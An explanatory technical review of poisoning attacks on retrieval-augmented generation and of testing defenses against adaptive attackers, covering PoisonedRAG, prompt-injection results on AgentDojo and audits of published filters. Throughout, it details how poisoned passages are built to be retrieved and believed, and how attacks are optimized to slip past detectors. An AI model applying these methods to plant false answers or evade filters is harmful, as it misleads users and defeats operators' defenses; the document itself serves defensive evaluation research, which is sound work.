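# Adaptive attacks on defenses for retrieval-augmented generation

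## How retrieval-augmented generation is poisoned and defended

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents related to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020 because language models sometimes invent facts and their knowledge stops at the end of their training data (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). An operator can add a document to a RAG system at any time without retraining anything. Bing, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and many company assistants use RAG.

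Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets anyone who can write to the document store also write to the model's input. That could be anyone who can edit an article if the store draws on Wikipedia, anyone with a web page if it draws on the web, or an employee if it holds a company's internal files. Poisoning a RAG system means planting documents in the store so that the system gives an answer the attacker has chosen.

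Researchers have proposed many defenses, but most of the evidence for them comes from static attacks, which were fixed before the defense existed and never changed to counter it. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works on RAG security in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that few defenses had been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

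### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its example. Suppose the document store is a copy of English Wikipedia.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits every article into chunks. Zou and colleagues used 100-word chunks in their Wikipedia test, which gave them about 21 million. The size is a compromise, since a long chunk obscures its main point and a short one can cut an idea off partway. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

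When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks. The score of a chunk T for a question Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness, usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that compares each candidate with the question more finely and reorders the list. The k passages that come out are the retrieved set, and in most experiments k is 5. For the example question, the set might hold a passage saying that Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, and another, less useful, about Tim Cook becoming CEO of Apple in 2011.

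In the last step, generation, the system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages, and the model writes "Sam Altman". This answer is grounded, meaning that it rests on retrieved documents and not on the model's memory alone.

No step in this chain checks whether a passage is true. The similarity score only measures whether a passage is relevant to the query, and the model is instructed to use the passages it receives. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *DenialRAG* that models often follow a coherent, authoritative-sounding passage even where it contradicts their parametric knowledge (what they learned in training). This tendency is useful when the passage is newer than the model, but poisoners also rely on it.

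### The two conditions and the two-part passage

Suppose the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook". The planted passage has to meet two conditions. It must reach the retrieved set for this question (the retrieval condition), and once there it must move the model to the false answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues derive both from a single optimization problem. The attacker picks M questions Q_1 to Q_M and a false answer R_i for each, and looks for a set of texts Γ to add to the database D so as to maximize

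(1/M) · Σ 1[ LLM(Q_i ; E(Q_i ; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ],

where E(Q_i ; D ∪ Γ) is the retrieved set from the poisoned database and the bracket counts 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. Solving this directly is close to hopeless for an attacker who cannot see inside the model or read the database. Meeting the two conditions separately is much easier.

A poisoned passage must both rank high in retrieval and mislead the model, and these goals conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question will score very high but contain no false claim, while one that states the falsehood well may use different words from the question and rank below the genuine articles. PoisonedRAG addresses this by building each passage from two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means concatenation.

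The piece I carries the false claim. A language model writes about 30 words supporting the attacker's answer, and the attacker tests them by giving them to a model as its only context. If the model does not give the false answer, the attacker generates a new text. Producing a text that worked took fewer than three attempts on average. The piece S is meant to get the text retrieved. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever (the black-box setting), S is a copy of the question, on the reasoning that a question is most similar to itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters (the white-box setting) can start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity score further.

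In an appendix to the 2024 version of the paper, Zou and colleagues tested the two parts of a poisoned passage separately and together. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries with Wikipedia as the database, the copied question alone produced the attacker's answer for 3% of the targets, the false claim alone for 69%, and the two together for 97%. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the false claim alone succeeded every time, so an attacker could have left out the copied question to evade a filter that looks for it, without reducing the attack's success.

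### What PoisonedRAG achieved, and what has changed since

With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. In the black-box setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, it succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents. Each figure is based on 100 target questions, and the databases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million clean texts. Results were similar for seven other models of the time.

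Planting five passages when the system retrieves five favors the attacker, since poisoned passages then fill nearly the whole retrieved set. When Zou and colleagues varied the mix on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage among the five retrieved, 76% with two, 84% with three, and 100% with five. A good part of the headline success rate therefore comes from poisoned passages outnumbering clean ones. The attack also sometimes failed because the planted text mentioned the correct answer and the model picked it.

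These numbers are now out of date. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-ran the black-box attack with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got success rates of 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on HotpotQA. When they expanded the Natural Questions database with more texts containing the correct answer, the rate fell to 11%, and to 3% with a larger expansion. Most questions retrieve only one correct passage from the original database, so the poisoned texts had little competition. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, likewise found that many attacks become much less effective once a system reranks its results.

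Poisoning remains a problem because the attacks have also changed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack for someone who can plant only one text per question. One of its variants presents the correct answer as outdated. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, that variant reached 50% and 20% on the two enlarged databases, compared with 11% and 3% for PoisonedRAG. DenialRAG goes further by naming the correct answer and explaining it away. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it and four earlier single-passage attacks on eight models, and no attack was the strongest on all of them. Holding against PoisonedRAG therefore shows only that a defense works against one style of poisoned text.

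Zou and colleagues also tried four simple defenses against their own attack:

- Paraphrasing the question before the search, so that the copied question no longer matches exactly. Success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. GPT-4 had written the false claims in fluent English, and any threshold that caught most of them also threw out a large share of the clean texts.
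- Deleting exact duplicates. This changed nothing, because the attacker generates each passage separately and no two are identical.
- Retrieving more passages, to dilute the poison. With 50 passages per question, of which at most five were poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA targets.

### How to count success and failure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. It describes the whole system. Two other rates describe a filter, which removes suspicious passages before they reach the model. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it removes.

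In a hypothetical test, a tester runs 100 targeted questions and retrieves ten passages for each. Of these 1,000 passages, 300 are poisoned.

| | Poisoned passages | Clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 240 | 35 |
| Filter lets through | 60 | 665 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

The miss rate is 60/300, or 20%, and the false-positive rate is 35/700, or 5%. If the system then gives the attacker's answer to 18 of the 100 questions, the ASR is 18%. Judging a filter takes both rates, since a filter that removes every passage has a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%. Papers use different names for these metrics. For instance, *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of poisoned passages removed, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and calls the false-positive rate the clean filtering rate.

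Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores rank poisoned passages above clean ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two poisoned passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.35 removes both poisoned passages and one clean one, while a threshold of 0.95 removes nothing, for a miss rate of 100%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so a filter with a good AUROC can still miss every poisoned passage.

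ASR can overstate an attack's success because most papers count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. They would count a reply that one document names Tim Cook but that the CEO is really Sam Altman. This mattered little in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, where string matching gave 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions and human readers gave 92%. It matters far more when a defense makes the model discuss conflicting evidence. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same answers both ways on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question. Under string matching, a version of the defense TrustRAG appeared to make no difference, with the attacker succeeding 60 times out of 100 both with and without it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the count was 11 with the defense and 35 without.

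### What the defenses examine

One family of defenses checks whether a passage reads like natural text. It includes perplexity filters and filters that look for odd stretches of wording inside a passage.

Other defenses compare the retrieved passages with one another. An attacker who plants five texts to push one claim tends to produce similar texts whose vectors lie close together, so GuardRAG and TrustRAG group the passages by similarity and remove the suspicious cluster. Another family of defenses uses disagreement between passages. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from small groups of passages and then combines the answers, so a few bad passages can affect only a few of them. Under stated assumptions, this can yield a certificate, a proof that up to a given number of poisoned passages cannot change the final answer.

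Defenses can also use two signals from the model itself. Astute RAG has the model weigh the retrieved text against its parametric knowledge, which helps with facts it learned in training, such as who runs OpenAI, but helps less with last week's news. *RevPRAG* (2024) analyzes the model's activations, its internal numerical states as it produces an answer, for patterns associated with poisoned input.

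Defenses can also change the pipeline without judging the passages, by rewriting the question, splitting the documents differently or reranking the results. They can also check where a document came from and give less weight to sources with no record of reliability. This last approach has had little attention. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 begin by planting content in the document store, while only four of the 56 defense papers start there.

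These signals are only indirect evidence of falsehood, since lies can be fluent, true passages can be clumsy, and five honest articles about one event will resemble each other. A defense works to the extent that its signal correlates with false content, and in a test that correlation may come only from how the testers made their poison. The copied question in PoisonedRAG is the clearest example. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) deleted it from the attack's published passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the miss rate of RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19% to 76%, although the passages were just as false as before. Tests of any defense therefore need to establish whether it detects falsehood or only a side effect of how the attack was made.

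## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Computer vision researchers met the same difficulty years before anyone poisoned a RAG system. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but a classifier mislabels it. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers retested published defenses against adversarial examples, using attacks designed for each defense. Nearly all of the defenses failed. The original tests had flaws that now recur in work on language models.

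### Three re-evaluations of image defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. A detector flags suspicious images so that the system can reject them, much as a RAG filter removes passages. Carlini and Wagner tried three kinds of attacker: one who does not know a detector exists, one who knows its design but has no copy of it, and one who has the detector itself, including its parameters. Against the first kind, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had reported, often because those papers had relied on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of clean images. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten detectors.

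One detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to a quirk of the dataset's image borders. The digits sit in the middle of a frame whose pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had raised those pixels slightly above zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, there was no such difference. The copied question in PoisonedRAG is the same kind of by-product of how an attack is constructed, or construction cue.

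An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. Another of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They found that their loss function, the quantity an attack tries to minimize, was badly scaled, and with a different one they succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a robust defense. Still, this was the one detector they did not consider completely broken, because the attack had to change the color images about five times as much as it would have without the detector.

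A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would raise the classifier's error. Seven of the defenses made the gradient useless without fixing the classifier's errors. They used steps that have no gradient, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The researchers substituted approximate gradients and averaged over the randomness, which broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Averaging over the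 random choices reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims made for them held up.

By 2020, nearly every new defense paper included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defenses and got past all of them. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had optimized a loss that did not track success. One defense used a separate detector for each class of image, and its designers' attack raised the scores of nearly all the detectors when it only had to fool one. Correcting this cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. The designers of another defense had added four loss terms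 together, almost without weighting them. Tramèr and colleagues instead blended each clean image with an adversarial one and searched for a proportion that passed both of the detector's checks, which reduced accuracy to zero.

They also warned against turning their attacks into a checklist, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Stopping a list of old attacks is therefore little more than a sanity check.

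### Twelve language-model defenses

Work on language models then repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content its developer forbids, while in a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text the model will read, such as an email. Prompt injection closely resembles RAG poisoning because both reach the model through documents, but it plants a command rather than a false claim.

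Most of the 12 defenses had attack success rates (ASR) near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The table gives the results for eight setups on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar on a user's behalf. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ASR in the table is the share of scenarios in which it carried out the attacker's instruction.

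| Defense | How it works | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Trained detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's own detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
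| Protect AI | Trained detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Trained detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect in the static column. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attack, but with it the model finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, so PIGuard may resist attacks partly by blocking too much. Results also depend on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, but the adaptive one succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Defenses outside the table did no better. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

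Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the MELON paper and its implementation.

The study used four kinds of attacker. Each one proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the best, and updates its method before proposing again.

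- A gradient attacker works out which word swaps would lower the loss and needs access to the model's internals.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes candidates and whose own weights change according to the scores.
- A search attacker leaves its weights alone. A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and an algorithm borrowed from evolutionary computing keeps a varied pool of them.
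- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model's reasoning and tool calls, though nobody told them which defense they faced.

On 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison somewhat favors the humans because it pools everyone's attempts. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

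### What changed in 2026

Some designers of defenses now test their own work against an attacker who knows the defense. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a description of the defense, a record of which tool calls it blocked, and 200 tries per case. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) says that claims about language-model safety need adaptive evaluation to be credible.

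The models have also become much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static injections had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that by fall 2026 attacks written by human contestants hardly worked on the most robust ones. The Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker out of 16 agents in eight teams that share notes and a leaderboard. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. Against the older Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 69% and 94%. Weaker Gemini models succeeded against Argon at most about 1% of the time in 150 tries. Anyone who had tested Argon with only those weaker attackers would have concluded that prompt injection was solved. The scenarios were synthetic, the injected actions were harmless,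 and Google's additional defenses were switched off, so the figures describe the bare model rather than a product.

Two other results from 2026 are more encouraging for defenders. Progent uses rules outside the model to decide which tool calls to allow. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) measured an attack success rate of 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it under an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is probably a poor attack, and the team acknowledges this limitation, since it wrote only one attack by hand and tested it on one small model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every setup that relied on the model to protect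 itself eventually failed. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when a filter written in ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it.

Neither success carries over easily to RAG. Progent can block an action, and a filter can look for a secret that the operator already knows. But a poisoned RAG system outputs a false statement, and the operator has no list of false statements to check for. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't prevent a poisoned document from causing a misleading summary.

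### The test, step by step

Tests of a defense should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers have made this assumption since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883. Operators often use published defenses, and attackers can guess others, so a result that depends on the attacker's ignorance can suddenly stop holding. The attacker still doesn't know everything. In Athalye and colleagues' work, the attacker knows how a defense draws its random numbers but not which numbers it draws.

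Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it involves identifying the signal the defense uses. A filter may base its suspicion score on perplexity, for instance, or on the similarity between passages. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found that complicated defenses depended on only one or two components, and that attacking those alone was easier and worked better. Removing components one at a time shows which ones matter.

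**Write the signal as a penalty.** If s(P) is the suspicion score of a passage P and the filter removes everything above a threshold τ, a suitable penalty is

L_det(P) = max(0, s(P) − τ).

The penalty is zero for any passage that gets past the defense and grows with the passage's distance above the threshold. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this form against one of the ten detectors they studied. It dropped to zero once an image looked at least as ordinary as the median training image.

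**Minimize both losses together, among passages the retriever still returns.** Let L_ans(P) be an answer loss that is low when the model gives the attacker's answer. The attacker looks for the passage that minimizes

L_ans(P) + λ · L_det(P), subject to P ∈ E(Q ; D ∪ {P}),

where E is the retrieved set, as before. The weight λ sets how much evading the filter counts against persuading the model. For an attacker who plants several passages, the set Γ takes the place of P.

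*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives an example from RAG, an attack that trains a language model to paraphrase a poisoned document using three kinds of feedback. Training rewards the paraphrase for keeping the document's meaning, which serves the generation condition, and for staying close to the question in the retriever's vector space, which serves the retrieval condition. A detection penalty for sharing wording with the question discourages the model from copying it.

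The choice of λ can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose a filter scores passages from 0 to 1 and removes those above 0.5, and the retriever returns both candidate passages, A and B. The answer loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the false answer after reading the passage. The model gives the false answer 80% of the time after reading A, which looks suspicious, and 40% of the time after reading B, which looks ordinary.

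| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer loss | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Suspicion score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Detection loss | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total with λ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total with λ = 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With λ = 0.5, the search returns passage A. The filter removes it, so the attack fails and the tester credits the defense. With λ = 2, the search returns passage B, which gets through the filter and succeeds 40% of the time. The two passages' totals are equal at λ = 1, so the search's choice changes there even though the defense stays the same. The filter does help, because it forces the attacker to replace a passage that works 80% of the time with one that works 40% of the time. But a test that used only λ = 0.5 would have put the attack's success rate at zero.

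A badly designed penalty causes the opposite problem. If the tester penalized the whole suspicion score and not just the part above the threshold, B's total at λ = 2 would be 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. A harmless passage that scores 0 on suspicion and never produces the false answer would total 1.0, so the attack would choose it over B. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, meaning that the attack keeps working on a detector it has already fooled. Their attack instead works only on the classifier while the classifier is still right, and only on the detector once the classifier is wrong. They used this method and a refinement of it to break four more image detectors. One had let through 2% of attacks in its designers' tests but let through essentially all of the new attacks.

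A tester using the weighted sum should try a range of values for λ and keep every candidate that passes the filter. Nasr and colleagues used such a sum against Data Sentinel. This defense prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the key. One term in the sum was for the attacker's target, and another, weighted 1.5, was for keeping the second model able to repeat the key. The attack got past the defense every time.

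A test should state how many tries the attacker had, because an ASR means little without that number, as the jump from 13% to 34% for Gemini 4 Argon illustrates. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap the attacker's computing power artificially, because a defense that only makes an attack ten times slower is no more robust. A tester still has to stop somewhere. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a curve of success against queries is more informative than a single figure. The attacker should also be able to reuse what it learns from one scenario in the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started each from scratch and in 95% when it could reuse strategies that had worked earlier.

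**Testers should try several search methods.** AutoAttack was the best automated tool for attacking image models when Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses, and its developers had already tried it on four of them. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with attacks designed by hand. The choice of method matters even more for text, where gradient attacks are unreliable. Kurakin and colleagues cite evidence that these attacks work less well on larger, newer models. Nasr and colleagues recommend that the designers of a new defense first try to break it by hand, since they know best where it is weak.

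A question should count as a success for the attacker if any of the methods worked on it, because a real attacker needs only one. A person should read a sample of the successes. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning attacker had raised its score by repeating a string, which exploited the scoring rather than the defense. Dahal and Xiong add a useful control by asking every question with clean and with poisoned documents, each time with and without the defense. They found that some defenses introduced the attacker's answer where it had been absent.

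An attack can have a low success rate because its search got stuck, even if the defense is weak. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of this problem for image classifiers, and several also apply to RAG. When the tester switches the filter off, the attack should return to its undefended success rate. More attempts should raise the success rate, random rewording should not beat the optimized search, and the adaptive attack should do at least as well as the static one. If any of these checks fails, the low success rate reflects a problem with the attack and is very little evidence of how well the defense works.

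### How far the comparison with images holds

The record from image classification is relevant to RAG because the two problems share the feature that most weakened image detectors. Those detectors measure a proxy, some statistic that happened to differ between ordinary and adversarial images, and RAG filters do the same. In both cases the attacker chooses an input after the defender has fixed the statistic and the threshold. Against a RAG filter, the attack then works if the attacker can find a passage with both a low answer loss and a low detection loss. A filter that measures fluency is a weak defense because false passages can be fluent. If the signal were tied more closely to falsehood, the attacker would have to make the passage less persuasive to evade it, as with passage B in the toy case.

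In other ways, attacking RAG is easier than attacking an image classifier. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so a defense can succeed by forcing changes that people can see. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested came close to this on handwritten digits, where it almost doubled the change an attack needed. A poisoned passage has no original to resemble, so the attacker can write a news report, a correction or a forum answer of any length, as long as it gets past whoever controls the document store.

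Attacks on text are harder to search for than attacks on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and use the gradient to predict the effect, but words have no intermediate values, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. A failed search over text is therefore weaker evidence of a robust defense than a failed search over images. That evidence also goes out of date faster, because attackers now usually search with a language model, and each generation of models is better at it.

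The retriever gives the defender some help, because a passage has to outrank its competitors before it reaches the model, and rewording it to evade a filter can push it out of the retrieved set. An image, by contrast, goes straight into the classifier. Testers therefore need to report retrieval survival, the share of altered passages that the retriever still returns for their target question. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that an attack tuned to vector search succeeded 38% of the time, but never in 50 trials once keyword search was added to the system. An adaptive attack, tuned to both kinds of search, succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, which erased much or all of the protection measured in the static test.

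Finally, an attacker who plants a page on the web may have no way to query a company's internal assistant, and cannot see which other passages it will retrieve alongside that page. This matters most for defenses that compare passages, because each passage's score depends on the others retrieved. Attackers can get around part of the problem by building a copy of the system and attacking that. In Carlini and Wagner's work on images, attacks on a copy of one detector fooled the original 98% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues put the success rate of the best attacks of this type at under 50% in most cases. In RAG, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) optimizes passages with full access to one retriever and reports that they carry over only in part to others. Attackers have more to work with when the assistant and its sources are public, since anyone can ask the assistant questions and download a source such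 as Wikipedia.

Many RAG experiments give the attacker even less. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran DenialRAG against five defenses, but their attacker does not know which one is in place. That is a fair model of many real attackers, but a defense that survives it has passed only a static test. It is safest to run the test twice, once with an attacker who has full knowledge and query access, and once with an attacker who has only what a realistic one would have. The difference between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. The operator can lose that protection if the details leak, even if the system stays the same.

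## Checking what a published detection result shows

A reader can often find the main weakness of a published result without building an adaptive attack, which takes a lot of work. The poisoned passages used in the test may contain an obvious cue. The paper may leave out how many clean passages the filter removed, or how often the defense itself led the model to a wrong answer.

Kumar and Sahaym developed several checks for such problems. They ran ten defenses on the same retrieved passages from four collections: Wikipedia text with questions from Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Seven were published methods. The other three were versions of a scorer they trained themselves, a small neural network that uses features such as a passage's length and how much of the question it repeats. They don't recommend the scorer as a defense, but it is useful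 because they could remove its features one at a time and see which ones it depended on.

### Two measurements of the poison

A tester can take both measurements before running any defense, using only the poisoned passages and the clean collection.

**Verbatim containment** is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question word for word. The tester lowercases both texts, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the passage contains the question as one unbroken string.

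**Length overlap** is the share of poisoned passages with a normal length for the collection. If ℓ5 and ℓ95 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the word counts of clean passages, and P is the set of poisoned passages, then

length overlap = (number of passages in P with between ℓ5 and ℓ95 words) / (number of passages in P).

Suppose ℓ5 is 100 words and ℓ95 is 300. If two of ten poisoned passages have 120 words and the other eight have 40, the overlap is 0.2. A filter that removed all passages under 100 words would catch the eight short poisoned passages and lose only about 5% of the clean ones. High containment and low overlap are therefore the warning signs.

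The table gives both measurements for PoisonedRAG passages in the four collections. The last column is ℓ95 divided by ℓ5, which indicates how much the clean passages vary in length.

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Spread of clean lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24.4 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.6 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 5.6 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

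Length overlap is zero for the legal collection mainly because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into chunks of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length falls outside the range. Length overlap is also a coarse measure. On Natural Questions, every poisoned passage had a length within the normal range, but most were near the short end, and length alone ranked poisoned above clean passages with an AUROC of 0.81.

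Kumar and Sahaym built two detectors, both too crude for serious use, to test how well surface cues alone can identify poisoned passages. One only checks whether the question appears in the passage, and the other only counts words. On the medical collection, both caught every poisoned passage. The word counter removed no clean passages, and the question checker removed 0.5% of them. Several of the real defenses also caught every poisoned passage there, but a perfect score on this test is not evidence that a filter does more than count words or look for the question. Kumar and Sahaym apply the same caution to any near-perfect result on poisoned passages that contain the full question or whose lengths fall outside the range of clean passages.

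### The poison in 21 published evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses and found that the poison in eight of them contained the target question. The poison in another five had a different cue, in most cases the same fragment of text repeated between two and ten times. In the evaluation of D-SCAN, a filter based on the model's attention, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had roughly 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used poison without a copied question, and Kumar and Sahaym could not classify the other six from the published material.

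Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense actually uses. Only one reported a ranking metric such as AUROC.

Two teams can both accurately report that they tested on PoisonedRAG even if they used different poisoned passages. The files that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG contain only the false claim, and their code puts the question in front when it inserts a passage. A team that loads the files directly gets a containment of 0, while a team that runs the code gets 1. TrustRAG reports removing the question, but according to Kumar and Sahaym, its released code leaves it in.

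The same checks apply to GuardRAG, a recent filter that removes suspicious clusters of similar passages. Jiao and colleagues report how many poisoned and how many clean passages it removes, which is more than most of the 21 evaluations report. They test it on the released PoisonedRAG passages, so a reader should check whether they added the question back to each passage. Their main results also come from three attacks that each plant five passages per question, so GuardRAG has a cluster to detect. A single planted passage per question would be a harder test.

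### Removing one cue at a time

If a filter detects false content, it should still work after the tester removes a cue and leaves the false claim unchanged. RAGuard fails this test. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced RAGuard on the premise that a poisoned text is retrieved only if it closely resembles the question. RAGuard therefore removes passages that are unusually similar to the question, in addition to checking their perplexity.

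When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so the filter had not simply become more lenient. Retrieval barely declined, because a passage can be similar enough to the question to reach the top ten without being so similar that it stands out from the clean passages there.

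TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar passages, and the five passages per question were still alike after the deletion. The deletion therefore weakened these two filters much less, even when Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of both.

Changing only the length is harder. The poisoned passages in the medical collection were too short, so Kumar and Sahaym first padded them to a normal length with sentences from clean documents. This also changed the content, since most of each padded passage was now real medical prose. They therefore repeated the test with the words of those sentences shuffled, which keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the meaning.

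With shuffled filler, TrustRAG's clustering stage went from missing no poisoned passages to missing 82.7%, while its false-positive rate stayed near 1%. Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer went from missing none to missing 98.6%. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the passages padded with real sentences but none of those padded with shuffled words. A perplexity filter followed the same pattern, so the added length did not cause the misses by these two defenses. An earlier draft of the study had led with the perplexity result, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew that result after this control.

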